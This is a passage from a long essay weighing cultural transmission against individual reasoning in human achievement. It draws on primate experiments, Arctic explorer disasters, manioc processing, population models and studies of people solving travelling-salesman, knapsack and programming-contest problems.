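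Frans de Waal and three other primatologists raised a different objection in 2008. The children had a parent nearby and were tested by their own species, while the apes were tested by humans, usually through a barrier. That could put apes at a particular disadvantage in the social tests, where they had to read a human's gestures and intentions. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins later added that the children had grown up in homes with people who pointed at things, while many of the apes had grown up in institutions. The comparison therefore mixes differences between species with differences in upbringing. Neither objection much affects the tie in the physical tests, unless the apes would have beaten the children under fairer conditions.

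Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) used a task that resembles cumulative culture more closely. They gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the previous one and gave a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53 hours. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and sometimes gave away stickers they had won, while the chimpanzees and capuchins rarely did anything similar. Children who received more of this help got further.

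Transmission clearly helped the children, but the first child in a group to open each stage had nobody to copy and must have found the solution by exploring the box. The box had only a few movable parts, so exploring it took no great insight. Even so, the chimpanzees had 30 hours to explore it, far more than the children had. Perhaps the chimpanzees were content with the rewards from the first stage, or perhaps buttons and dials made more sense to children who had grown up with toys.

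Later work has slightly narrowed the gap between apes and humans. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary failed to solve a new puzzle in three months, but that 14 of them learned it after researchers trained other chimpanzees to demonstrate it. Apes can therefore copy at least some things that they don't invent. Eva Reindl and Claudio Tennie found in 2018 that young children who built towers one after another, with earlier towers to learn from, did not build them steadily higher. Since young children are already excellent at copying, this suggests that steady improvement also requires something that develops later.

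## Evidence from small societies and prehistory

One person can work out most laboratory tasks in an hour or two. Joseph Henrich builds his case on much harder skills, such as living off the land in the Arctic. In *The Secret of Our Success*, he argues that people spread across the world by accumulating knowledge over many generations, and that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. In their review, *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2017) were sympathetic to this general view.

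### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships, a hand-picked crew and food for three years to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and when food ran short the men set out on foot. All 129 members of the expedition died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd noted in *Culture* that Inuit had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. The Netsilik Inuit taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he brought his crew through the passage alive.

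*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes some of what Franklin's men would have had to learn. The Inuit made their clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore five layers on their feet. In winter they hunted seals at breathing holes in the ice. The hunter felt out the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler, laid a bit of down over the opening, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Inuit had no good wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed woven sinew to the back, which has to withstand stretching when the bow is drawn.

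Starvation isn't confined to harsh places. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes how Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the rainforest of Panama in 1854, against the advice of the local Cuna. Their fishhook broke and they couldn't make another that worked. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mostly on palm nuts that damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the others.

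These disasters show that intelligence doesn't quickly replace inherited knowledge. They are weaker evidence about how well the explorers reasoned, because survival requires solving many problems at once. Suppose survival takes ten separate skills, and a stranded party has an 80% chance of working out each one in time. Its chance of learning all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Nearly nine in ten such parties would die, even though the average party would learn eight of the ten skills.

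Franklin's men also had ships' food for most of the time they were trapped, so they had little reason to practise hunting seals until they were already weak. There were probably also too many of them. In 1923 the explorer Knud Rasmussen counted only 259 Netsilik in their whole territory, and a hundred extra hunters might have gone hungry there even with Inuit skills. A commenter quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019), a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, argued that explorers didn't need to reproduce the Inuit harpoon, only to find some way to kill seals, and that they could have used metal and timber from their ships. That is an easier problem than reproducing Inuit techniques, though Franklin's men still failed to solve it.

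Stranded people have sometimes survived without local teachers. In 1743 four Russian walrus hunters lost their ship and were stranded on an uninhabited island in Svalbard with a musket, a dozen charges, an axe and a few other tools. They made spears and a bow from driftwood and scrap iron and lived on reindeer, foxes and polar bears. Three of the four were still alive when a ship found them six years later. They improvised their tools, but they came from an Arctic coast and had inherited a way of life that taught them a great deal about cold and animals.

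The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better test, because they knew their habitat well. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of their older people, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, and that their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They remembered the lost tools but couldn't rebuild them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, which suggests they had needed them all along.

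For about 40 years, experienced hunters who knew what they were missing failed to reinvent the kayak. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people readily design whatever they need. However, the community was small, and a kayak that nearly works can drown its maker, so each test put a lot at risk.

### Manioc and the limits of one cook's experience

Henrich's main example from cooking is manioc, or cassava, a root that feeds many people in Amazonia. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid before anyone drinks it, leave the solids for about two days, and then bake them. Grating breaks the cells and exposes the compounds to an enzyme that splits them, releasing cyanide that can then wash out or evaporate.

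A cook who wanted to save work might boil the root and skip the other steps. This would seem to work, because boiling removes much of the bitterness and prevents most of the immediate sickness. But the remaining cyanide can cause goitre and nerve damage years later. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd point out in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that amounts too small to taste can do serious long-term harm. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* adds that young people learning the full method would rarely have seen cyanide poisoning, because the method prevents it.

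One household could find out little by itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that skipping a step raises the yearly risk of illness from 1% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, someone would have to observe about 760 person-years of each method. A family of eight would need nearly two centuries. Two villages of 80 people, one using each method, could do it in about ten years if somebody kept count. The same noise affects selection, but selection can act across many villages over many centuries.

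The earlier steps are much easier to discover. In 2017, 98 people in western Uganda fell ill after eating badly processed cassava flour, and two died. People are likely to remember a meal that made them ill. Cassava also becomes less bitter as the cyanide washes out, so a cook can use taste to judge progress, as the searcher uses clicks in Simon's safe. People could therefore have found a fairly safe method by ordinary experiment. Only the last steps, whose benefits take years to appear, need Henrich's explanation, and some of those may have had other advantages, such as better flour.

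Henrich also points to Africa, where Portuguese traders introduced manioc (cassava) without Amazonian methods of preparing it, and where chronic poisoning remains a problem. A commenter quoted by Slate Star Codex, who had discussed this with a colleague from central east Africa, thought the colleague would disagree. According to the commenter, people there know that cassava can make them sick, plant it away from children and goats, and rely on it mainly when better crops fail. This account is second-hand, but it fits the medical evidence. When Hans Rosling and other doctors investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981, they found that families knew a safer way to process cassava but had shortened their usual method because drought had left them too hungry to wait.

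The Amazonian half of the comparison is stronger. The anthropologist Darna Dufour reported that Tukanoans have none of the disorders that accompany heavy cassava diets in Africa. Their processing probably explains much of this, but they also eat fish, and protein helps the body dispose of cyanide.

Other food customs show the same lack of explanation. People in the Americas traditionally add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. According to Henrich, when researchers asked why, people said it was just their "custom". In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant and nursing women from eating the fish most likely to poison them. The women explain these shared taboos in quite different ways. Some LessWrong readers suspected that the odder explanations were stories told for fun, like a parent's warning that a child's face will stick if the wind changes, which is possible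 but has not been shown.

Boyd and colleagues also cite the use of chilli peppers, which they say probably protected people from germs in meat. But in 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines and found little evidence that infection explains the use of spices in hot countries. A custom may look like a clever adaptation mainly because someone has thought of a benefit for it.

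### Disputed details

Readers also disputed smaller points in *The Secret of Our Success*, such as Henrich's claim that the stranded explorer would have to cook any seal he caught. Commenters on Slate Star Codex objected that the Inuit ate freshly killed seal raw, though they cooked some of the meat they brought back to camp. An explorer could have eaten without a lamp but would still have needed one for warmth and drinking water.

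Another claim was that the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had lost the ability to make fire. Beth Gott reviewed the evidence in 2002 and argued that the lack of reliable reports of Tasmanians making fire doesn't show that they couldn't. Europeans saw them carrying burning torches, but people who can make fire may still prefer to carry it in a wet climate.

Henrich also contrasted human runners with four-legged animals, whose breathing is locked to their stride. Dennis Bramble and David Carrier, whose 1983 paper he cited, reported that human runners usually lock their breathing to their stride too, but can switch between several ratios. This weakens but does not refute his point that people can run efficiently at many speeds. None of these corrections affects the Franklin or Polar Inuit cases.

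### Cognitive niche or cultural niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker attributes much more of human success to individual minds. John Tooby and Irven DeVore had used the phrase "cognitive niche" for a way of living that relies on working out causes and effects. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison, armour and speed over many generations, whereas humans can devise a trap or a way of removing the poison within one lifetime. Pinker thinks people do this by using intuitive theories of physics, geometry, biology and psychology to design a solution in their heads, which they then try and adjust.

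Pinker accepts that people learn from one another. A hunter who teaches someone else to hunt still knows how to do it, so language lets people share know-how while giving up very little. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond the ordinary course of history.

Pinker's best example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of Amazonia. The hunters recognised an active burrow by the insects around it, smoked it, sealed the other exits and dug where they heard movement. After several holes missed the animal, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first attempt. If the man invented this trick on the spot, he did far better than a random guesser would have.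 But he may have seen someone do it before, and Pinker credits the hunters' reasoning partly to earlier generations.

Tracking is clearer evidence of individual reasoning, because no two trails are the same. Louis Liebenberg, who has worked with hunters in the Kalahari, described how they infer from a few signs what an animal was doing and where it was probably going, then head there to look for fresh tracks. They learn much of what they know about animals from earlier generations, but they have to work out where each animal went.

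Pinker also tried to explain how such a mind could be general. Foragers had no use for algebra or constitutional law, yet their descendants can learn both. He proposed that people reuse ideas about space and force for abstract subjects, as when they say that an inheritance "went to" someone, and can combine these ideas without limit. This fits the breadth of what individuals can learn, but it doesn't show how much they can discover alone, and Pinker stresses that abstract reasoning doesn't come easily to people.

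Boyd and colleagues replied that individual intelligence cannot explain why people adapt so well, even if people can easily copy what others work out. Suppose a useful behaviour brings a benefit of 10 units, and the effort of working it out alone takes away 3, leaving 7. Copying takes no effort, but conditions change, so a copied behaviour may be out of date. Copiers average more than 7 while they are rare, so they multiply. As more of them copy other copiers, their behaviour becomes less reliable, until it is right only 70% of the time. Everyone then averages 7, just as they would if nobody copied.

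Culture therefore helps a population adapt only if it also improves the supply of good behaviours. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it can do this when people copy mainly because their own evidence is poor, when small improvements accumulate, or when learners can pick out successful teachers and combine what they learn from them. They think this combining can produce complex techniques "without any intelligence, save that required to distinguish among more- and less-successful teachers".

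This is about as strong a statement of the rival view as anyone has made. But it describes only what could happen, and it assumes that useful variants already exist for people to combine. The dispute leads to a testable prediction. If techniques come from understanding, at least some of the people who make a tool should know why it works, whereas many may have no idea if techniques come from copying and selection.

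### What Hadza bowyers know about bows

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood tested this among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, whose men hunt with bows they make themselves. Boys start making toy bows at about three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bowyers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow. The researchers compared the answers with experiments and engineering research.

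The bowyers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to be based on custom rather than performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones. The researchers found no evidence that some bowyers knew significantly more than the rest, which counts against the idea that a few experts understand the bow and everyone else copies them.

Boyd concluded that a complex technology can evolve with only partial understanding. The interviews show that people can make and teach a good bow with partial understanding, but they don't show how much the people who developed it knew. Most drivers can't explain how a gearbox works, even though the engineers who designed it could. Partial understanding may also be very useful to an inventor. A bowyer who knows what makes an arrow fly faster can choose promising changes even if he is wrong about what makes the bow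 noisy.

In ASU News, Harris treated the two theories as compatible, because the Hadza seemed more likely to have causal knowledge about some features of their weapons than about others. To find out whether that knowledge guides improvement, researchers would have to watch what bowyers alter when their wood or prey changes, and compare the success of those alterations with that of random ones.

### Population size and toolkits

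Henrich proposed in 2004 that Tasmanians had lost complex skills because there were too few of them. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 Tasmanians lived there with only about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people had on the mainland. In Henrich's model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck. The average skill z changes each generation by

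Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N),

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much copies vary, N is the number of learners, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. When N is large, the luckiest copy is good enough to make up for the typical loss, and skill rises. When N is small, skill falls. The dividing line is a population of e^(α/β − ε), so a technique that is harder to copy needs many more people to sustain it.

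| Typical loss divided by variation (α/β) | Population needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 9 | 4,500 |
| 11 | 34,000 |

As in blind search, the gain grows only with the logarithm of population, but here the gains accumulate over generations. The learners in the model don't reason. If real learners could correct some of their mistakes by thinking about how a tool works, α would be smaller. Lowering α/β from 9 to 7 cuts the population needed by a factor of about seven, so a modest amount of understanding could substitute for thousands of people.

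Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 with fishing tools from ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. At the extremes, Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. The pattern had exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had more people than Yap but fewer than half as many kinds of tool. With only ten societies, a few unusual islands can greatly affect the result.

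Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They showed that models like Henrich's produce the effect only under conditions they considered implausible. For instance, learners must be able to find and copy the best person in the whole population, whereas children in foraging societies learn a lot from their parents. Vaesen's team also argued that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Several studies of hunter-gatherers had found no link between population size and the number of tools, and some had found more elaborate tools where food is less certain.

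Henrich and others replied that the relevant number is how many people exchange ideas, which a census of one tribe may not capture. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can measure the exchange. In 2020 Andrea Migliano and colleagues did so among the Agta of the Philippines, using wireless sensors to record who spent time near whom, and then simulated the spread of inventions through those networks. Inventions accumulated faster in the simulated Agta networks than in fully connected ones, which agrees with Derex and Boyd's experiment on partially connected groups. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) argues that movement between camps helped foragers develop cumulative culture.

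The link between population size and technology therefore remains uncertain, and confirming it would not decide between copying and intelligence, since both predict it.

### Why technology came so late

People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but farming is less than 12,000 years old and steam engines about 300. Individual brainpower does not easily explain why people made little besides stone and wooden tools for so long. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals with little intelligence and no culture. Weaverbirds, for example, build intricate nests through an ability that evolved by natural selection.

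Some archaeologists explain the delay by a late change in the mind, such as a new capacity for symbols. In *From hominins to humans*, Kim Sterelny (2011) rejected this explanation because supposedly modern skills appear early in some places, vanish and reappear. He thought people became "behaviourally modern" once they could reliably pass on what they knew. This matches the losses in Greenland, where skills disappeared within a generation although brains stayed the same.

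The argument from timing assumes that brains stayed the same. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the modern, rounder shape of the brain emerged only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows what difference the shape made to people's thinking. The unstable climate of the last ice age may also have made farming impractical, however clever people were.

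Anything that builds on itself also starts slowly. If knowledge doubled every 20,000 years, it would double 15 times in 300,000 years, and half of it would date from the last 20,000, without any change in brains or ways of learning. (Growth since about 1750 has been far faster than this.) The long delay shows that a large brain isn't enough to produce technology in one lifetime or a thousand, but a large brain may still have been necessary for technology to accumulate.

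In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope uses similar reasoning to argue that human history gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in the abilities of AI systems. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if it preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learn. He argues that human abilities took off when culture began to preserve this learning, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

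Pope's estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth as much as one generation of natural selection. If a brain update is worth one bit and a generation of selection is worth about a thousand, as in MacKay's example, Pope's factor falls from 100,000 to about 100. Culture could still be much faster than genes, but how much faster depends on the relative value of a brain update and a generation of selection, which nobody has measured.

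A critic on LessWrong replied that we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to draw Pope's conclusion. Many animals already pass on some of what they learn, for example by letting their young imitate them, so it would be surprising if passing on more offered a huge advantage that had gone unused. The critic suggested that the decisive event might have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread faster than people forgot them. The critic also thought that fire, trade or symbolic language could have mattered more than the amount of information passed on. Another reader defended Pope, arguing that imitation in animals carries far less information than speech and doesn't convey why a technique works.

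The critic is right that the cause is still unsettled. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists the cultural niche alongside hypotheses about diet, running, shrinking prey and social manoeuvring. But even if Pope's account is correct, it is compatible with Wentworth's inference, because individual brains still do the learning and Wentworth had allowed that transmission might be the bottleneck.

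### How people first found the techniques

John Schilling, another commenter on Slate Star Codex, remarked that an inventive creature that can't pass on its discoveries is only a slightly better ape, but that there is nothing to pass on unless someone invents it. The examples of starving explorers and puzzled cooks are evidence about transmission. To learn about invention, we need to know what people tried before they succeeded.

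Some techniques seem hard to reach through small changes to earlier ones. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* compares the spear-thrower with the bow. Both use leverage, but a bow also stores energy in bent wood, and lengthening or reshaping a spear-thrower won't make it do that. Someone had to notice a springy branch and put it to use. That could have happened by accident or while making a snare, so the difference between the two weapons doesn't prove that the bow came from insight, but repeated small changes to older weapons don't fully explain it.

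Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and use them to analyse weapons from stabbing spears to bows and poisoned arrows. A poisoned arrow seems to require much thought, since the poison works out of sight and after a delay. The Hadza interviews are a reason for caution, because people can make a weapon well without understanding all of it. Understanding may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a copied technique keeps working while the situation stays the same, but people often need to know why it works before they can adapt it to new materials or tasks.

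One well-documented invention shows how reasoning and luck can mix. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters found that a kayak veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, which didn't help. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, but they were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them under the waterline. The hidden rudders kept the kayaks steady, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined them into the modern kayak keel.

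Boyd and colleagues use this story to illustrate how small changes and accidents accumulate, and the decisive improvement was unintended. But Reimer needed very few tries to get close to a solution. He had identified the problem, worked at the stern, where a change could solve it, and borrowed an idea from a different kind of boat. A hunter who altered his kayak at random would mostly have changed the seat, the paddle or the skins. Nobody recorded the failures that came before the first bow or the first safe manioc, so we can't tell whether those searches were as well directed as Reimer's.

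## People on computationally hard puzzles, alone and in crowds

Researchers can count a puzzle's possible solutions and record every attempt, including the failures, so puzzles allow a fairly direct check on whether people's guesses are better than chance. Many of the puzzles researchers have used are NP-hard, and people do well on some of them. This success is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it may seem, because the label "NP-hard" is a poor guide to how hard a particular puzzle is.

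### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

The definition concerns the worst cases, which may be very different from typical ones. In the travelling salesman problem, the best-known example, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a map and returns to the start. A map with n towns has (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. For 120 towns that is about 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ routes. But if the towns lie on a circle, the shortest route is easy to find because it follows the circle. Acuña and Parada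 (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, note that really hard cases seem to be rare in practice, and that good programs exploit the structure of typical ones. In 1986 a computer found the shortest route through 2,392 cities in 27 hours, according to MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000), in *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*. That map had more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible routes.

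Finding the best answer can also be much harder than finding a good one. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that, for towns on a flat map, an efficient method can find a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest. Someone who draws a route 5% longer than the shortest has therefore not solved a problem that is hard in the complexity-theory sense. To judge how good people's guesses are, we need to know how rare routes that short are and how many tries people needed to find one.

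### Drawing a short route

In two experiments published in 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave 45 people maps of 10 towns and another 20 people maps of 20 towns, with up to five minutes to draw the shortest route they could. They compared these routes with those produced by simple methods. One, called "nearest neighbour", always goes to the closest unvisited town. Another starts with an imaginary rubber band around the outermost towns, then stretches it to take in the remaining towns one at a time, always choosing the detour that adds the least distance.

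| How far the route exceeded the shortest, on average | 10 towns | 20 towns |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Best person on each map | 0% | 1.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, average starting town | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, best starting town | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Rubber band | 0.9% | 4.1% |

The average person did worse than the rubber-band method. MacGregor and colleagues emphasised that the best human routes were consistently better than those of the simple methods, but this compares the best of 20 or 45 people's routes with the only route the rubber-band method produces for each map.

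People still did far better than random guessing. There are 181,440 routes through ten towns, so a group of 45 random guessers has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the shortest. Someone in the human group found it on each of the six new ten-town maps. In both experiments, the average person's route was better than 99.9% of random routes. A random guesser would need about a thousand tries to do that well, so people's knowledge gave them an advantage of at least ten bits. The true figure is probably much larger, because a random route through 20 scattered towns is usually more than twice as long as the shortest.

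In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues tested 40 people on larger maps. On maps of more than 70 towns, people's routes were about 11% longer than the best a computer could find, and the gap no longer widened as the maps grew. The time people took rose almost linearly, by about 1.7 seconds per town.

| Towns | Possible routes | Typical time one person took | Time for ten billion people to try every route |
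|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 23 seconds | under one second |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 41 seconds | 70 days |
| 40 | 10⁴⁶ | 75 seconds | 3 × 10²⁸ years |
| 120 | 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ | 3.5 minutes | 9 × 10¹⁷⁸ years |

(The last column assumes that each person tries one route per second, with no repeats.) People spent much of the time drawing. When Dry and colleagues subtracted the time that other people needed just to trace a finished route, about 1.1 seconds per town remained for deciding. People evidently search at most a tiny fraction of the routes. As the number of towns rose, their times grew more slowly than the number of steps in any standard method the researchers considered, though this may be partly because people see many towns at once.

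People narrow the search partly by following one simple rule. The shortest route always visits the outermost towns in order around the edge, since any other order makes the route cross itself, and removing a crossing saves distance. In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 routes followed this rule. A typical map of 20 random towns has eight on the edge, so the rule excludes all but one in 2,520 of the possible routes. That still leaves about 2.4 × 10¹³ routes, so people must be using other information too.

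### Whether people's changes are better than random

Acuña and Parada studied what people do when they can try again. They recorded 6,441 routes by 28 Chilean students on 28 maps, about eight routes per student on each map. After every try, the students learned how much longer their route was than the shortest one, and they could then change it. Because the researchers knew the best answer, they could tell whether each change was an improvement, a comparison that was missing from the canoe and arrowhead examples.

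They scored a change by comparing the links between towns that a student kept with those the student removed:

move quality = (share of kept links that belong to the best route) − (share of removed links that belong to it).

Suppose a route has 20 links, 14 of them right. A student removes four links, one of them right, and keeps 16, 13 of them right. The move quality is 13/16 − 1/4, or about 0.56. Random changes would average zero, because they would remove right and wrong links at the same rate. The students' average was reliably above zero.

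The effect on the number of tries could be large. On one map, a student found the shortest route on the 16th try. The researchers ran simulated annealing 1,000 times on the same map, and its best run took 1,600 steps, even though they had limited it to routes that follow the edge and never cross themselves. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the students may have tried many routes in their heads, and Acuña and Parada analysed only finalists in a competition, who had come within 5% of the shortest route on every map.

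Move quality fell as students made more tries on the same map. Acuña and Parada suggested that the students had run out of ideas and were changing things more randomly. This resembles Campbell's view that people guess blindly once they have used what they know, although these students had a good deal of knowledge to use first. The students may also have made the obvious corrections early, so that even a skilled student would have found later improvements harder to spot.

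These results are strong evidence for a better-than-chance generator, but much weaker evidence for a general-purpose one. The students had nobody to copy. However, MacGregor and colleagues wrote a short procedure that sketches the outline of the map, travels around it, and adds inner towns along the way. On maps of 10 to 100 towns, its best routes were on average within 3.5% of the length of the best human ones. Even pigeons choose better routes than chance through three to five points on a screen.

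Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, tested whether this ability is general by asking people for the *longest* route instead of the shortest. They argued that someone with general spatial intelligence should be about equally good at both tasks. But people were significantly worse at finding long routes, and did worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest unvisited town. The researchers took this as support for a specific, inborn ability to find short routes. Practice might also explain the difference, since people take short routes every day and almost never look for the longest. Either way, someone who could work out a good method for any new puzzle might have been expected to think of going to the farthest town each time.

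### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem is less visual. The solver must choose the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight such puzzles, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. One puzzle had ten items. On average, the puzzles had 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack until nothing more would fit.

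People tried only about 14 different sets of items, and found the best one in 37.4% of attempts. Random packing with as many tries would have succeeded about 10% of the time. On average, one full knapsack in 143 was the best, and at that rate a random packer would need about 67 tries to reach a 37.4% chance. People's guesses therefore cut the number of tries to about a fifth, a reduction of a little over two bits, which is far less than on the maps.

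The average value of their solutions was 97.4% of the maximum, but a knapsack filled at random already averages 85.3%. For many practical purposes, packing items at random until the bag is full works reasonably well, and it doesn't require searching through the 1,381 possibilities.

Murawski and Bossaerts also found that people tended to begin with the items worth the most for their weight, a shortcut computer scientists call the greedy algorithm. Fewer people solved the puzzles where this shortcut works only after several items have been chosen correctly. People were also reluctant to remove items they had packed early on, so a bad start often spoiled the attempt. Their first full knapsack strongly predicted how close their final one came to the best possible.

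The experiment also suggests what a crowd could add. Each person visited only 3.6% of the possible contents, including part-filled knapsacks, but the 20 people together visited 42.1%. The researchers saw this as evidence of very different strategies. However, 20 people who each visited a random 3.6% would together visit about 52%, so these people overlapped somewhat more than random searchers would, as we would expect if many of them used the same shortcut. At least one person found the best answer quickly on every puzzle. Only 2.7% of attempts at the hardest puzzle succeeded, so one person working alone would probably have failed.

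A group benefits from a member's correct answer only if somebody notices it. Of the people who found the best knapsack on their first attempt, 31.2% failed to find it on the second, which suggests that most did not know they had been right. Comparing two knapsacks is easy because the screen shows their values, but nothing shows whether a better one exists. A group that pooled its results could keep the most valuable knapsack its members had found without knowing it was the best possible. If members had to judge solutions without a reliable score, adding people might make the group's choice worse. *The more the merrier?*, which used travelling salesman puzzles among others, warns that increasing a group's size may harm its decisions.

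### Programming contests where everyone could copy

Contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012 left the closest thing to a complete public record of people trying solutions and copying each other's. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 19 of them in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. Each contest lasted about a week and set an NP-hard task, such as folding a model protein or planning deliveries by truck. Entrants wrote programs in MATLAB, and MathWorks scored them mainly on their results and speed. The contests averaged 120 participants each and drew 47,967 entries in all.

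As soon as MathWorks scored an entry, anyone could see the score and copy the code. From 2004 on, though, entrants couldn't see one another's code for the first two days, and the researchers left those days out. The prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mostly for reputation.

The best program at the end of a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first entry. Nearly everyone copied code, and every entry except the first in each contest contained at least one line from an earlier one. In only 3.8% of entries were at least half the lines new. Half of all entries were almost identical to the leader at the time, and only about 6% took the lead.

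Miu and colleagues distinguished tweaks, which were small changes to the leading program, from leaps to something very different. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among those that took the lead, so a tweak was between five and eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a successful leap improved the score by about 11 times as much on average (0.0033 against 0.0003, on a scale for comparing contests).

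Sixteen tweaks at 0.0003 add up to 0.0048, and one leap adds 0.0033, so tweaks produced about three-fifths of the progress and leaps about two-fifths. Per entry, leaps advanced the group slightly more than tweaks, because failed leaps didn't damage the leading program. These shares are only approximate because the sizes of the gains varied enormously, but neither kind of change was negligible.

Selection and copying clearly contributed a great deal. An average entry contained code that had first appeared in 49 different earlier entries, although its author had usually taken it from no more than five recent ones. Successful entries drew on the work of 19 people on average. Programmers didn't have to study all 49 sources, because copying the leader's code also gave them what the leader had copied. As in Derex and Boyd's virus experiment, copying also reduced variety, because most people worked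 on one solution and may have left promising alternatives unexplored.

The number of tries suggests that the generator also contributed a great deal. Across all contests, people wrote 483,173 different lines of code, or about 25,000 per contest. If a program consists of 200 lines chosen from those 25,000, there are about 10⁸⁸⁰ possible programs, and almost none of them would run. Blind sampling could not succeed with the roughly 2,500 entries in a contest. But the contests allowed cumulative selection, so random changes to a working program are a more useful comparison. Lenski's digital populations each tested about 12 million programs, and more than half failed to evolve EQU. The programmers improved much longer programs with a few thousand entries.

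The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and entrants could presumably test changes on their own computers before submitting them. Some may have run many trials to adjust a single number. The fairest test would have been to make random edits to the leading entries and count how many took the lead, but nobody appears to have done this. A random change to a MATLAB program will usually stop it from running, so a 6% success rate at beating the best program so far looks far better than chance. Random edits seem even less likely to produce a leap.

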